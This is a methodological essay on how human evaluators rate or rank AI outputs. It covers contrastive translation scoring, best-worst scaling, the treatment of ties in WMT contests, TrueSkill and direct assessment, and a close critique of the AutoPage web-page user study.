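Researchers can show outputs side by side without asking for a preference. In *Contrastive ESA*, Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026) showed professional translators one to four translations at a time. The translators marked errors and gave each translation an absolute rating from 0 to 100. Each range of scores had a description, such as "needs light proofreading", and two translations could get the same score. The study covered ten Japanese versions of each English text, nine by machines and one by a human.

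| Translations on screen | Seconds per segment | Disagreement between translators, in points | Errors marked per segment | Mean of the ten systems' scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78 | 20.0 | 1.9 | 72.9 |
| 2 | 55 | 19.0 | 1.3 | 79.7 |
| 3 | 54 | 17.0 | 1.5 | 76.9 |
| 4 | 59 | 19.0 | 1.6 | 76.8 |

Zouhar and colleagues recommend showing three translations at once because this cut the time by 31% and reduced the average disagreement from 20 points to 17. The evidence that showing several at once improves system rankings is weak, because small samples of the judgements reproduced the full ranking about equally well whether translators saw one translation or four.

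The ratings also depended on how many translations were on the screen. When translators saw more than one, the mean score for the same translations rose by 4 to 7 points, and the gap between the best and worst systems shrank from 22 points to between 16 and 19. Disagreements in points tend to be smaller when scores are closer together, so part of the improvement in agreement may come from narrower scoring rather than better judgement. To compare scores from different years, a team would have to keep the number of translations on the screen the same.

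The quality of the neighbouring translations mattered less. On average, a translation scored about 0.5 points lower when a stronger one was on the screen. Zouhar and colleagues chose the neighbours at random, so this effect should largely even out across systems.

Clearer instructions reduced disagreement almost as much as comparison did. In a smaller experiment that showed one translation at a time, Zouhar and colleagues added a tutorial, fuller guidelines and a scale with described levels. Disagreement fell from 15.9 to 13.4 points, but each segment took about 11% longer.

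Translators marked fewer errors when they saw several translations together, so they may have missed some. In *Beyond Prompts* (2026), three language models ranked translations better by accuracy and fluency when they saw two together, but they found fewer of the errors. The results for people are mixed, since the translators in the study by Song and colleagues found more major accuracy errors in the Chinese–English texts when they saw translations side by side.

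### Formats that force a choice

Best-worst scaling makes raters give a partial ranking, because they must name a best and a worst item even if two seem equally good. Kiritchenko and Mohammad compared it with independent ratings, using both methods to score how positive or negative 3,207 words and short phrases are. They collected about 64,000 annotations with each method and calculated split-half reliability, the correlation between the results from two random halves of the annotations.

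Reliability was 0.98 for best-worst scaling and 0.95 for ratings. The gap was much wider for items that people found hard to place. For positive phrases that contain a negative word, such as "nothing wrong", reliability was 0.79 for best-worst scaling and 0.17 for ratings.

Kiritchenko and Mohammad report that best-worst scaling needed only 30% as many annotations as independent ratings to reach a reliability of 0.95. But they count one answer about four terms as one annotation, the same as a rating of a single term. When both methods reached 0.95, each term had appeared in best-worst questions about 12 times and had received 10 ratings, so raters looked at slightly more terms with best-worst scaling. Picking two terms out of four may still be quicker than rating all four, but the time saved would probably be smaller for summaries, which take much longer to read.

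Two experiments compared ratings with forced choices for generated summaries. In *Investigating Crowdsourcing Protocols for Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Summaries*, crowdworkers saw summaries by four systems and either rated each from 1 to 5 or picked the most and least factually consistent. In *How to Evaluate a Summarizer*, they saw summaries by four systems and a human, and either rated each from 1 to 7 or ranked all five without ties. In the table, the first number is for ratings and the second is for forced choices. Agreement is Krippendorff's alpha, and split-half reliability is calculated from the systems' scores.

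| Quality judged | Summaries | Forced format | Agreement | Split-half reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual consistency | CNN/Daily Mail | Best and worst | 0.04 / 0.16 | 0.46 / 0.88 |
| Factual consistency | XSum | Best and worst | 0.22 / 0.25 | 0.93 / 0.90 |
| Coherence | CNN/Daily Mail | Full ranking | 0.22 / 0.43 | 0.96 / 0.98 |
| Repetition | CNN/Daily Mail | Full ranking | 0.27 / 0.18 | 0.95 / 0.91 |

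The first row is the strongest evidence for forcing a choice. Many of those ratings were 4s and 5s, and the four systems' averages all lay between 3.86 and 4.02. One half of the ratings predicted the other half poorly, while the forced choices were much more repeatable. The suggested explanation is that forced choice made crowdworkers distinguish summaries they would otherwise have given the same score. On XSum, a set of one-sentence summaries that varied more in quality, ratings worked about as well as forced choices.

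Ratings of repetition also bunched at the top, but forced ranking made agreement on repetition worse, and annotators reported that the summaries were difficult to rank. Two summaries without any repetition are equal in that respect, whereas two that score 4 for factual consistency may contain different mistakes. You therefore can't tell from bunched ratings alone whether a forced choice will help. How much of the order raters have to supply also matters. Ranking five summaries requires the rater to order all ten pairs, while best-worst scaling leaves the middle two of four unranked.

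Better agreement didn't always make it possible to distinguish more systems. For coherence, agreement almost doubled with ranking, but ranking and rating found significant differences between the same systems. For repetition, ranking left more systems statistically indistinguishable than rating did.

Crowdworkers can give more information if they also say how close a forced choice was. In the study of factual consistency, some crowdworkers scored the difference between the best and worst summaries on a three-point scale, and the researchers weighted the choices by these scores. Agreement rose to 0.29 for CNN/Daily Mail and 0.31 for XSum. With ten-point ratings instead of five-point ones, agreement was 0.13 for CNN/Daily Mail and 0.30 for XSum. The ten-point ratings also had a split-half reliability of 0.95 on XSum, the highest of any format tested.

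None of these experiments isolates the effect of banning ties, because the groups also did different tasks. The people who could give equal scores were rating, and those who couldn't were choosing or ranking.

### Time and cost

Comparing all possible pairs takes a lot of time. In *Which Method(s) to Pick when Evaluating Large Language Models with Humans?*, Popp, Keck and colleagues had 20 people judge eight texts, two from each of four language models. Five people used each of the four formats. Comparing all 28 pairs took 61 minutes on average, compared with 38 for best-worst scaling, 33 for yes-or-no questions and 26 for ratings on a five-point scale. Three of the five people who compared pairs called the task tedious or exhausting, and some started to skim the texts.

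GPT-4 came first in every format, while the order of the other models varied. With only five people per format, that variation may be due to chance. Popp and colleagues also estimate that a full comparison of the four models would cost €169 with ratings and €3,673 with pairs, a gap that is mostly due to pairs needing 299 participants and ratings 32. They calculated those participant numbers from the same small groups, so the cost gap is less trustworthy than the difference in time per person.

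In *How to Evaluate a Summarizer*, ranking whole groups of summaries produced reliable coherence scores in less working time than rating did. For repetition, ranking was less efficient at first but caught up as annotators put in more time, because each ranking took less work.

### Agreement and correctness

Raters can agree with each other and still be wrong. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had one group of crowdworkers rate the overall quality of 900 texts from 1 to 5 and another group mark ten types of error in the same texts. The crowdworkers saw two texts at a time but gave each its own absolute rating, so they could give both the same score.

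Hosking and colleagues then estimated how much each type of error lowered the overall score. Refusing a reasonable request had the largest effect. Factual errors and misrepresenting information from the request had much smaller effects. A system could therefore get a higher overall score than its competitor while making more factual mistakes.

The crowdworkers were not simply careless. Hosking and colleagues included some responses to a different request, and crowdworkers scored these below the other text in the pair more than 97% of the time. Their agreement about factual errors was 0.64 on a measure where 1 is full agreement, which Hosking and colleagues describe as good. But crowdworkers reported more factual errors in the mismatched responses, even though answering the wrong question does not make a statement false. Their general impression of a response seems to have affected their judgement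 of the facts.

In a further experiment, Hosking and colleagues tested whether a confident tone could create such an impression. They instructed language models to write either cautiously or assertively, and carefully checked a sample of the responses themselves. When refusals were excluded, crowdworkers found fewer factual errors than the researchers did, and the gap was larger for assertive responses. Crowdworkers also reported more factual errors in cautious responses than in ordinary ones, whereas the researchers found the opposite. If the researchers' checks were right, the crowdworkers were wrong about which of these two kinds of response contained more errors.

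The experiment used ratings, so it doesn't show whether people make the same mistake when they compare responses. If they do, banning ties could make the mistake harder to notice. Raters who can't decide which of two responses is more accurate would tend to pick the more confident one, and this shared tendency would make them agree more often.

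## Records of the machine translation contests

The longest record of people ranking groups of outputs comes from WMT, a yearly machine translation contest. It began as a workshop in 2006 and became the Conference on Machine Translation in 2016. Research groups enter systems that translate the same texts, and the organisers rank the systems mainly by human judgement. They publish the individual judgements, so other researchers can check how much the final ranking depends on the scoring method.

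WMT annotators could declare ties, so the contests did not test forced choice. Their records still show how much the treatment of ties mattered, and what went wrong when organisers combined rankings of many different groups of systems into one score per system.

### Five translations at a time

In the 2010 contest, an annotator saw a source sentence, a human reference translation and five competing translations. The annotator ranked the five from 1 (best) to 5 (worst), with ties allowed. The organisers then split every ranking into ten pairwise results. Ranks of 1, 2, 2, 4 and 5, for example, gave nine wins and one tie. All wins counted equally, whether the translation ranked first was compared with the one ranked second or the one ranked fifth.

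Annotators ranked translations in groups of five to save time. *Simulating Human Judgment in Machine Translation Evaluation Campaigns* (Koehn, 2012) notes that ranking five at once yields ten pairwise results faster than ten separate comparisons do. But 17 systems competed in translating English into Czech, so each group left out most of them. The organisers drew the five at random for each sentence. They also entered the human reference as if it were another system, to catch careless annotators.

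Until 2011, a system's official score was the share of its pairwise results that it won or tied:

score = (wins + ties) / (wins + ties + losses).

### How the treatment of ties reversed two systems

*A Grain of Salt for the WMT Manual Evaluation* (Bojar, Ercegovčević and colleagues, 2011) reanalysed the 2010 judgements. About 17% of all pairwise results were ties, and the order of two English–Czech systems depended on how those ties were counted. CU-BOJAR won or tied 65.6% of its comparisons and PC-TRANS 62.1%, but PC-TRANS had more outright wins, 49.4% to 45.0%.

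The first two rows of the table are the published scores, and the other two follow from them by arithmetic.

| Treatment of a tie | CU-BOJAR | PC-TRANS |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as a win | 65.6% | 62.1% |
| Counts as a loss | 45.0% | 49.4% |
| Left out | 56.7% | 56.6% |
| Counts as half a win | 55.3% | 55.8% |

When ties gave neither system an advantage, the two scored almost the same. CU-BOJAR tied in about 21% of its comparisons, compared with 13% for PC-TRANS. Bojar and colleagues suggest that PC-TRANS tied less often because it was a commercial product built from different resources, and its translations looked unlike those of the other systems. CU-BOJAR used Moses, a toolkit that several competitors also used. Counting ties as wins therefore rewarded systems for resembling their competitors. Bojar and colleagues recommended leaving ties out, and the organisers did so from 2012.

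If the organisers had banned ties, the annotators would have had to make this decision instead. If they had broken every tie at random, the expected scores would be those in the last row. If they had consistently broken ties for or against PC-TRANS, its score could have been anywhere between 49.4% and 62.1%, and nobody could have told from the data how much of it came from ties.

The tie rate also affects kappa, which measures agreement between annotators beyond what chance would produce. Across all languages, two annotators judging the same pair agreed around 66% of the time. The organisers assumed that they would agree by chance a third of the time, which gave a kappa of 0.49. Bojar and colleagues estimated chance agreement from the actual share of ties, at 37%, and got 0.45. If ties were banned, chance agreement would be 50%, and the same 66% would give a kappa of 0.32. Kappas from studies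 with and without a tie option are therefore hard to compare.

### Two systems that annotators couldn't separate

CU-TECTO, another English–Czech system, appeared with CU-BOJAR in 81 groups. It ranked higher in 37 (45.7%), lower in 29 (35.8%) and tied in 15. Yet its official score was 60.1%, below CU-BOJAR's 65.6%.

The official score covers every group in which a system appeared, with different sentences and opponents, while the head-to-head result covers only the 81 groups that contained both systems. The 37 to 29 lead could also easily be chance, since a sign test gives a p-value of about 0.4.

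To find out which system was better on these sentences, Bojar and colleagues had the main developers of the two systems compare the translations without knowing which system had produced each one. There were 63 different sentences. Each developer slightly preferred their own system, and they gave the same answer for only 35 sentences. Four more people judged the same pairs. Three of the six annotators favoured CU-BOJAR and three favoured CU-TECTO, with 125 votes to 118 overall. All six agreed on only 24% of the sentences.

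Much of the disagreement was about standards. Annotators could mark both translations as fine or both as wrong, and the number of sentences each annotator marked "both wrong" ranged from 9 to 36. One source sentence said that a company had awarded a tunnel contract, but the reference translation said that the company had received it. Both systems had followed the source. Three annotators marked both translations as fine and three marked both as wrong, depending on whether they trusted the source or the reference. A ranking would have recorded both judgments as ties.

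In a separate evaluation that Bojar and colleagues describe, people read short translated texts and answered yes-or-no questions about them. CU-TECTO came first, but when a small group ranked translations of the same texts, it was again among the lowest. Its output was fairly grammatical but often contained the wrong word, so annotators may have disliked translations that readers could still understand.

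Individual rankings could be very noisy. Two systems translated "It's not completely ideal" into the same Czech sentence. One annotator ranked the two copies second and fifth, and on another occasion fifth and fourth. The annotator could have given them the same rank, so people don't always use a tie option, even for identical outputs.

The organisers later removed such cases by showing each distinct translation once and giving its rank to every system that had produced it (Bojar, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2016, *Findings of the 2016 Conference on Machine Translation (WMT16)*). This raised the number of pairwise results in 2016 by 75%, to 569,287, without extra work for annotators. A unique-score rule would undo this improvement if raters had to score each copy separately.

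### Turning pairwise results into an order

Random grouping also gives some systems harder opponents than others. Lopez (2012), in *Putting Human Assessments of Machine Translation Systems in Order*, gives an example with four systems, A, B, C and D, listed from best to worst, in which the better system always wins. B loses to A three times and beats C and D once each, so it wins 2 of its 5 comparisons. C loses once to A and once to B but beats D twice, so it wins 2 of 4. C gets a higher score than B, although it is worse, because B happened to meet A more often.

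Lopez proposed choosing the order that contradicts as few judgements as possible. For each pair of systems, he subtracted the losses from the wins. If 30 judgements favour A over B and 20 favour B over A, an order that puts B above A gets a penalty of 10. The best order has the lowest total penalty over all pairs. Computer scientists call finding this order the minimum feedback arc set problem. It is very hard in general, but a program solved all 25 ranking tasks from 2010 and 2011 within a few minutes.

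In 16 of the 25 tasks, no ranking could agree with every pairwise majority, because some systems beat each other in a cycle. Over all tasks, the best rankings had a total penalty of 396, compared with 1,140 for the official formula and 979 for the formula that leaves ties out. In the 2011 English–Czech task, CU-MARECEK beat every other system head to head but had the third-highest official score.

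The lower cost doesn't prove that these orders are closer to the truth, since the method was designed to minimise it. Koehn tested this by simulation. He gave each of 15 imaginary systems a known average quality, drew a random quality for each translation, and ranked the translations in groups of five. With 10,000 pairwise results, Lopez's method put 17.6% of system pairs in the wrong order, compared with about 13% for simple win rates. A narrow majority in a few comparisons is often due to chance, but Lopez's method still favours orders that agree with it.

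However, the simulation assumes that every system has one true quality and that all annotators are judging that same quality, so circles can arise only by chance. If real annotators care about different things, a circle may reflect their preferences, and such a simulation can't show which method handles that best. The simulation also leaves out ties.

Koehn's formula averages a system's win rates against each opponent, as the Borda count does, so meeting a strong opponent unusually often doesn't lower the system's score. In the simulation, the formula performed about the same as the pooled win rate, probably because random grouping had already given the systems a similar mix of opponents. It would matter more if the groups were less balanced.

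### Reporting clusters instead of places

A complete ranking does not show how uncertain each system's rank is. Koehn therefore bootstrapped the judgements 1,000 times, ranked the systems each time, and discarded each system's 25 best and 25 worst ranks. A system's remaining ranks form its rank range, such as third to sixth. Systems with overlapping ranges go into the same cluster.

For English–Czech in 2012, about 22,000 pairwise results split 13 systems into six clusters. For French–English, about 13,000 results separated only the last of 15 systems from the others. More data separates more systems, but with diminishing returns. Koehn estimated that with 15 systems and typical differences in quality, 12,000 pairwise results would separate half of all pairs of systems at the usual 5% significance level, 40,000 would separate 70%, and 350,000 would separate 90%.

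WMT treated systems in one cluster as tied, which can be misleading. In the French–English results, the top system had a rank range of 1 to 3 and the fourteenth had a range of 12 to 14. They shared a cluster only because a chain of systems with overlapping ranges connected them. The individual rank ranges are more informative about whether two systems are equally good.

### TrueSkill

From 2014, WMT calculated its rankings with a version of TrueSkill, which Microsoft had used to match players in online games. Sakaguchi, Post and Van Durme adapted it in *Efficient Elicitation of Annotations for Human Evaluation of Machine Translation* (2014). Each system has an estimated ability μ and an uncertainty σ. The program adjusts both after every pairwise result, and an unexpected result changes the ability estimates more than an expected one.

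Suppose system 1 beats system 2. Its estimated ability then rises by

(σ₁²/c) × v(t/c, ε/c),

where t is μ₁ − μ₂, ε sets how close two translations must be to count as a tie, and c combines the two uncertainties with the randomness of single results. The function v(x, e) is φ(x − e)/Φ(x − e), where φ is the normal curve's height and Φ the area to its left. If c is 1, ε is 0.25 and the systems are 1 unit apart, v is 0.39 when the stronger one wins and 1.73 when the weaker one wins. An upset therefore moves the estimate more than four times as far. Ties also count, so a tie between two supposedly unequal systems brings their estimates closer together.

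Sakaguchi and colleagues tested how well different methods predicted whether researchers would judge a new comparison between two systems a win, a loss or a tie. When trained on 400 of the researchers' judgements, TrueSkill predicted 48.4% correctly and average win rates 46.0%. With 6,400 judgements, the figures were 49.7% and 49.5%. Some of TrueSkill's advantage at 400 judgements may come from its training data, because it could select which systems to compare next and concentrated on closely matched ones.

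Even always predicting the most common outcome for each pair of systems would have been right only 52.5% of the time. Knowing which systems made two translations is little help in predicting which translation an annotator will prefer. A system can have a clearly better average and still lose many individual comparisons, which is why the contests needed tens of thousands of comparisons.

### How many translations to rank at once

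Bojar and colleagues (2011) found that agreement fell as sentences got longer. When the easy comparisons against the reference were excluded, kappa was above 0.4 only for sentences of up to about 10 words, and half of all sentences had 20 words or more. They recommended putting fewer translations in a group, at least for long sentences.

That advice is plausible, since five versions of a long sentence are a lot to keep in mind, but it could not be tested on the 2010 data because every group had five. In the comparison of CU-BOJAR with CU-TECTO, six people judged only two translations at a time and their average kappa was still just 0.41, which hints that smaller groups might not help much. But the two systems were nearly equal in quality, so they would be hard to separate in a group of any size.

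Sakaguchi and colleagues trained TrueSkill on results for two to five translations at a time, taken from rankings of five, to study how much information a group provides.

| Training data | Correct predictions, pairs | Correct predictions, groups of five |
|---|---|---|
| 400 pairs or groups | 47.9% | 49.2% |
| 6,400 pairs or groups | 49.5% | 49.8% |
| 400 pairwise results in total | 47.9% | 45.9% |
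| 6,400 pairwise results in total | 49.5% | 49.5% |

A group of five translations was more useful than one pair, but its ten pairwise results were less useful than ten results from separate pairs, at least when data was scarce. This may be because all ten results from one group concern the same sentence and come from the same annotator. The experiment can't show whether people judge more carefully when they rank fewer translations, because the annotators had always ranked five.

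Much later, Zouhar and colleagues tested this more directly by varying the number of translations on the screen, and they recommended showing three. They also asked six annotators for the largest number they could handle at once. Two annotators said two, three said three and one said four. None of them wanted to judge five together, although they were marking errors and giving absolute ratings, which takes more work than ranking.

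### Why direct assessment replaced ranking

In 2016, WMT tried an absolute rating method, called direct assessment, alongside its usual ranking. A crowdworker sees one translation and the reference, and moves a slider from 0 to 100 to show how well the translation expresses the reference's meaning. The organisers standardised each worker's ratings and averaged them for each system. They hid damaged translations among the real ones and excluded workers who didn't reliably give the damaged ones lower scores. Only 735 of the 1,307 workers who rated meaning passed this check, and the organisers kept about half of the judgements.

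The two methods gave similar results, even though researchers did the ranking and crowdworkers did the rating. Across seven translation directions, the correlation between the systems' TrueSkill scores and their average direct assessments ranged from 0.920 to 0.997. But one very bad system can make the correlation high if it scores badly on both methods. For Russian–English, the correlation was 0.961 with all ten systems and only about 0.78 when recalculated from the published scores without the worst one. Among the other nine, PROMT came ninth in the ranking and fifth in direct assessment.

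Knowles reports that WMT made direct assessment its main method in 2017 because of these correlations. Graham (2016) also gives practical reasons in *Direct Assessment*, a set of slides from the conference. Ranking took about eight hours of annotation per system, and direct assessment might produce good clusters in half that time or less. Crowdworkers could also do all the work for translations into English, whereas ranking depended on the participating researchers. Graham warns that the comparison was unfair, because the organisers had merged identical translations for ranking but not for direct assessment.

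Bojar and colleagues (2016) also wanted to judge each translation in isolation, so that a system's score would not depend on the quality of the other translations shown with it. They also wanted to measure absolute quality, which pairwise results cannot do.

In the 2016 results, the best German–English system and the best Turkish–English system both had a TrueSkill score of 0.82, but their average direct assessments, before standardising, were 75.8 and 57.1. Some crowdworkers may have rated more harshly than others, so the exact gap is uncertain, but the ratings suggest that the best Turkish–English system's translations were much worse. The TrueSkill scores are relative, so they show only that both systems were well ahead of their own competitors.

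### New trouble with absolute scores

Direct assessment was meant to make each score independent of the other systems, but standardising the scores brought some of that dependence back. A system that often shared a batch with excellent human translations got a lower standardised score.

This mattered little while annotators rated single sentences, because nearly every batch of about 100 contained all the systems. From 2019, WMT increasingly had annotators rate whole documents, sentence by sentence, so that they could consider context. A batch then had room for only a few documents and could not include every system. For some languages, two systems shared fewer than half of the batches in which either appeared.

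Knowles recalculated rankings from 2018 to 2020 after removing some of the translations. If standardising only corrected for harsh and lenient annotators, the removal should not have changed the order of the remaining systems. The table shows how many of the rankings changed.

| Translations removed | Order changed, single sentences | Order changed, documents | Clusters changed, single sentences | Clusters changed, documents |
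|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 4 of 21 | 18 of 25 | 1 of 21 | 12 of 25 |
| Worst system | 4 of 21 | 18 of 25 | 3 of 21 | 10 of 25 |
| Best system | 0 of 21 | 17 of 25 | 1 of 21 | 10 of 25 |

Many of these changes were small, such as two nearly equal systems swapping places, but some were larger. For English–German in 2020, Knowles lowered the ratings of the human translations to imitate a contest with weaker human translations. When she divided them by 1.5, the system AFRL was in a higher cluster than PROMT_NMT, but dividing them by 2 reversed that order, even though nobody's rating of either system had changed.

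Scores from absolute rating therefore still depended on the candidate set. In a ranking, this dependence is part of what the score means, but here it came from how the organisers distributed the work and processed the ratings. They could reduce it by having every annotator rate all systems on the same documents. Knowles also suggests giving all annotators one shared batch to measure how harsh each of them is.

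Knowles found that some documents were hard for almost every system to translate, so a system could score badly because annotators had rated its translations of those documents.

### Marking errors before scoring

Direct assessment was also less reliable than having experts mark and classify every error, according to Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues in *Error Span Annotation*. But detailed error marking is slow and expensive. In their compromise, ESA, annotators highlight errors as minor or major, without classifying them further, and then give an absolute rating from 0 to 100. WMT adopted ESA in 2024. According to *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (2025), professional annotators used it in 2025 for all but two of the language pairs with human evaluation. The other two used the more detailed error marking.

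Even this absolute scale had a relative element. Under the ESA instructions reproduced by Zouhar and colleagues, 0 meant nonsense and 100 meant perfect, but annotators also had to give better translations higher scores than worse ones. They could do this only roughly, because they saw one translation at a time.

WMT (2026) announced that it would show several translations together in 2026, as one of the year's largest changes. It will use the contrastive version of ESA that Zouhar and colleagues tested. WMT has therefore returned to judging translations in groups, but without ranking them. Ties should be common because the scale now moves in steps of 5 points.

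Showing translations together may still affect the ranking. In the experiment by Zouhar and colleagues, the human translation ranked fifth of ten when annotators saw one translation at a time and third when they saw three or four. The systems ranked near it had similar scores, so chance may explain the difference. The researchers also chose at random which translations to show together, whereas WMT planned to use dynamic sampling in 2026 so that people could evaluate every submitted system. If dynamic sampling mostly shows strong systems alongside other strong ones, the small effect of neighbouring translations on scores will no longer even out, and plain averages could put the strong systems at a disadvantage.

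## A published study read closely: eight web page generators

The web page comparison used in many of the earlier examples shows what the unique-score rule does in practice. It comes from *Human-Agent Collaborative Paper-to-Page Crafting for Under $0.1* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, October 2025, later revised), which introduced AutoPage, a program that turns a research paper into a project web page with text, figures and tables.

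AutoPage divides the work among several language-model agents. One plans the page, others write the text and choose figures, and separate checkers look for errors at each stage. Authors can make corrections, but in the user study AutoPage ran without their help. The other seven systems were single language models that produced a whole page at once. All eight used the same extracted text and page templates, so the comparison was fair in that respect.

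### How the students scored the pages

Twenty undergraduate and graduate students each spent about two hours on the study. For every paper, a student skimmed the eight pages and formed a rough order, then scored the best page (with a 10 or 9, for example) and the worst before fitting in the other six. The students can hardly have checked many pages against the papers in that time, so their scores probably reflect the pages' appearance and readability more than their accuracy.

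Ma and colleagues chose unique scores mainly to reduce the uneven scale use they saw in their pilot studies. They also wanted finer distinctions than ordinary ratings provide, although the rule forces raters to give different scores even to equally good pages.

They also cite as an advantage that students had to see all eight pages before scoring any. This should stop people from giving extreme scores to the first pages they open. The precaution is sensible, but it doesn't require unique scores. Students could look through all eight pages and then rate them with ties allowed, much as Zouhar and colleagues had translators rate several translations on one screen.

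### Two sets of scores

Because unique scores only rank the pages, Ma and colleagues ran a second study with absolute ratings. Participants rated each page from 1 to 5 on readability, content, layout, visual appeal, and whether formulas and images displayed correctly. The table compares the four systems whose unique-score averages appear in the paper's text.

| System | Average unique score, 1 to 10 | Average win rate it allows | Average rating, 1 to 5 |
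|---|---|---|---|
| AutoPage | 7.66 | 67–95% | 3.91 ± 0.10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.87 | 55–84% | 3.54 ± 0.22 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 6.07 | 44–72% | 3.58 ± 0.24 |
| GPT-4o mini | 3.45 | 6–35% | 2.73 ± 0.19 |

The win rates in the third column are calculated from the averages using the rule. The ranges are wide because the averages don't show which two numbers each student left unused. With an average of 7.66, AutoPage could have beaten a typical competitor in two-thirds of groups or in nearly all of them.

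The average doesn't show how often AutoPage came first either. If the students followed the examples in their instructions, the best page in each group got a 9 or a 10. AutoPage averaged 7.66, so it can have come first in at most 83% of the groups. It might have come first in none of them, because a system that came second every time, behind a different winner in each group, could also average 7.66.

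### AutoPage's lead

Ma and colleagues conclude that people prefer AutoPage's pages to its competitors' pages. Their evidence supports this, because AutoPage came first in both formats and had the highest average for each of the five qualities. The candidate set also had no weaker variants of AutoPage that could have inflated its average.

Ma and colleagues don't report how many groups the students scored, so it's unclear how certain the lead is. If students ordered the pages at random, the difference between AutoPage's and Gemini's scores would have a standard deviation of about 3.5 points from group to group. Assuming that much variation, the standard error with one group per student would be 0.77 points, almost as large as the lead of 0.79. With ten groups per student, it would fall to 0.24, and the lead would look reliable.

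Even then, the 200 groups are not independent observations, because they come from only 20 students. If all the students scored the same ten papers, and the lead varied by 1 point between students and by 1 point between papers, the standard error would be 0.46. The lead would be 1.7 times that, just short of the usual threshold for significance. AutoPage's lead of 4.21 points over GPT-4o mini would be clear in any of these cases. Ma and colleagues plot 95% confidence intervals for the averages but don't say whether they allowed for repeated judgements by the same students.

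AutoPage's lead of 0.79 points also doesn't show whether most students preferred it to Gemini. If the winner was typically 3 points ahead, whichever one it was, AutoPage would have beaten Gemini in about 63% of groups. But the same averages are possible, though unlikely, with a win rate as low as 18%, if AutoPage usually lost by 1 point and occasionally won by 9, or as high as 98%, if it usually won by 1 and occasionally lost by 9.

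The ratings have a similar problem, because Ma and colleagues don't define the figures after the ± sign. They can't be standard deviations of single ratings, because GPT-4o mini's readability score is given as 3.18 ± 0.25, and whole-number ratings with that average must have a standard deviation of at least 0.38. If the figures are 95% intervals, AutoPage's lead of 0.33 over Grok is statistically significant. If they are standard errors, the lead is about 1.3 standard errors and could be due to chance.

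### Why people preferred AutoPage

Ma and colleagues attribute the result to AutoPage's visual design. The separate ratings can confirm this at least in part, but the unique scores can't, because each one is a single score for the whole page.

| Quality | AutoPage | Best competitor | AutoPage's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readability | 3.90 | GLM-4.5-Air, 3.89 | 0.01 |
| Content | 3.89 | Grok 4 Fast and GLM-4.5-Air, 3.68 | 0.21 |
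| Display of formulas and images | 3.92 | Grok 4 Fast, 3.49 | 0.43 |
| Layout | 3.93 | Grok 4 Fast, 3.54 | 0.39 |
| Visual appeal | 3.91 | Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4 Fast, 3.60 | 0.31 |

AutoPage's largest advantages were in how the page displayed and was laid out, and it had almost none in readability. These differences fit the researchers' explanation, and they are more useful than the 7.66 to someone improving a competing system. A team working on GLM-4.5-Air, for example, would learn that the model's text reads as well as AutoPage's but its layout, at 3.14, needs work.

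The comparison would be most informative about AutoPage's design if AutoPage and one of its competitors used the same underlying model. Ma and colleagues built versions on several models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, but in describing the user study they call the system only "AutoPage". If the students saw the Gemini version, the difference between AutoPage and plain Gemini shows what dividing the work among agents added. If they saw another version, part of the difference may come from the model.

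### Second and third place

Of the two runners-up, Gemini leads Grok by 0.80 points in the unique scores but trails it by 0.04 in the ratings. The difference in the ratings is far too small to establish an order between them.

The size of the change is more informative than the swap. In the unique scores, AutoPage's lead over Gemini and Gemini's lead over Grok are almost identical, at 0.79 and 0.80 points. In the ratings, the first lead shrinks to 0.37 and the second disappears. Taken as measurements, the unique scores would mean that AutoPage improved on Gemini by about as much as Gemini improved on Grok, which the ratings contradict.

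Several explanations are possible. Students may have found Gemini's and Grok's pages close in quality but still preferred Gemini's fairly consistently, which would produce a clear gap in a ranking. They may also have cared about something the five rated qualities left out, or weighted those qualities unequally. Different people may have done the rating and the ranking. The gap in the unique scores may also be partly due to chance, and how likely that is depends on how many groups there were.

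Ma and colleagues say that the results of the two studies agree strongly, and conclude that forced scoring faithfully captures what people prefer. Among the four systems in the table, the two formats give the same order for five of the six pairs. But three of those five pairs were easy to order because they include GPT-4o mini, which was far behind in both formats. Agreement on such pairs is weak evidence that forced scores can separate systems of similar quality. If the same students took part in both studies, they may also have remembered and repeated their first answers.

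### What 7.66 says about quality

The scores are relative, so AutoPage could have averaged 7.66 with much worse pages if the other systems' pages had been worse too. The average therefore doesn't show that its pages were between "Decent" and "Good", where the scale's labels would put them.

AutoPage's rating of 3.91 is better evidence than its unique score of 7.66 that its pages were fairly good. Converted to a five-point scale, 7.66 becomes 3.96, close to the rating, but the match is a coincidence. The same conversion turns GPT-4o mini's 3.45 into 2.09, well below the 2.73 people gave it when they could rate freely. AutoPage's lead over GPT-4o mini covers 47% of the available range in the unique scores and 30% in the ratings.

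Even the ratings only show quality by these participants' standards. Ma and colleagues also had an automatic judge, instructed to be strict, score the pages from 1 to 5. It gave AutoPage an average of 2.15 to 2.40 for layout, depending on the underlying model, whereas people gave it 3.93. Both are absolute ratings on five-point scales, but they give very different impressions of how good AutoPage is.

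A page made by a person would have given readers a useful point of comparison. Ma and colleagues already had such pages, because their benchmark pairs more than 1,500 papers with the project pages the researchers published for them. If they had replaced one of the weaker systems with these pages, the study could have shown how often students preferred AutoPage to the researchers' own work. That result would still be relative, but most readers roughly know how good researchers' project pages are.

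### Whether the task is difficult

The ranking rule would create a large gap in scores even on an easy task. If eight skilled designers each made a page and the students agreed on which they liked least, that page would average close to 1 or 2. The large gap between AutoPage and weaker systems such as GPT-4o mini therefore can't show how difficult the task is, though Ma and colleagues argue that it does.

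The ratings support a narrower claim, that GPT-4o mini probably struggled with part of the task. It averaged 2.41 for displaying formulas and images, below the middle of the scale, and Llama 3.1 70B did slightly worse, at 2.34. But four of the seven competitors averaged more than 3 overall, and all the models in the user study are now at least a year old.

*Design Creativity Bench* (Rusia, Bhole and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on a related task, using a method that can show whether a task is hard. The study gave 15 models 160 short descriptions of app and website screens, such as dashboards and settings pages. Each description had a list of yes-or-no requirements, such as whether the design includes the right values and a control for each action. The weakest model met 93.4% of the requirements, human designers met 98.0%, and the strongest model, Claude Opus 5.5, met 99.2%. Turning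 a long paper into a web page is a different job, so the results don't apply directly, but they make it doubtful that producing an acceptable page is still hard for the best models.

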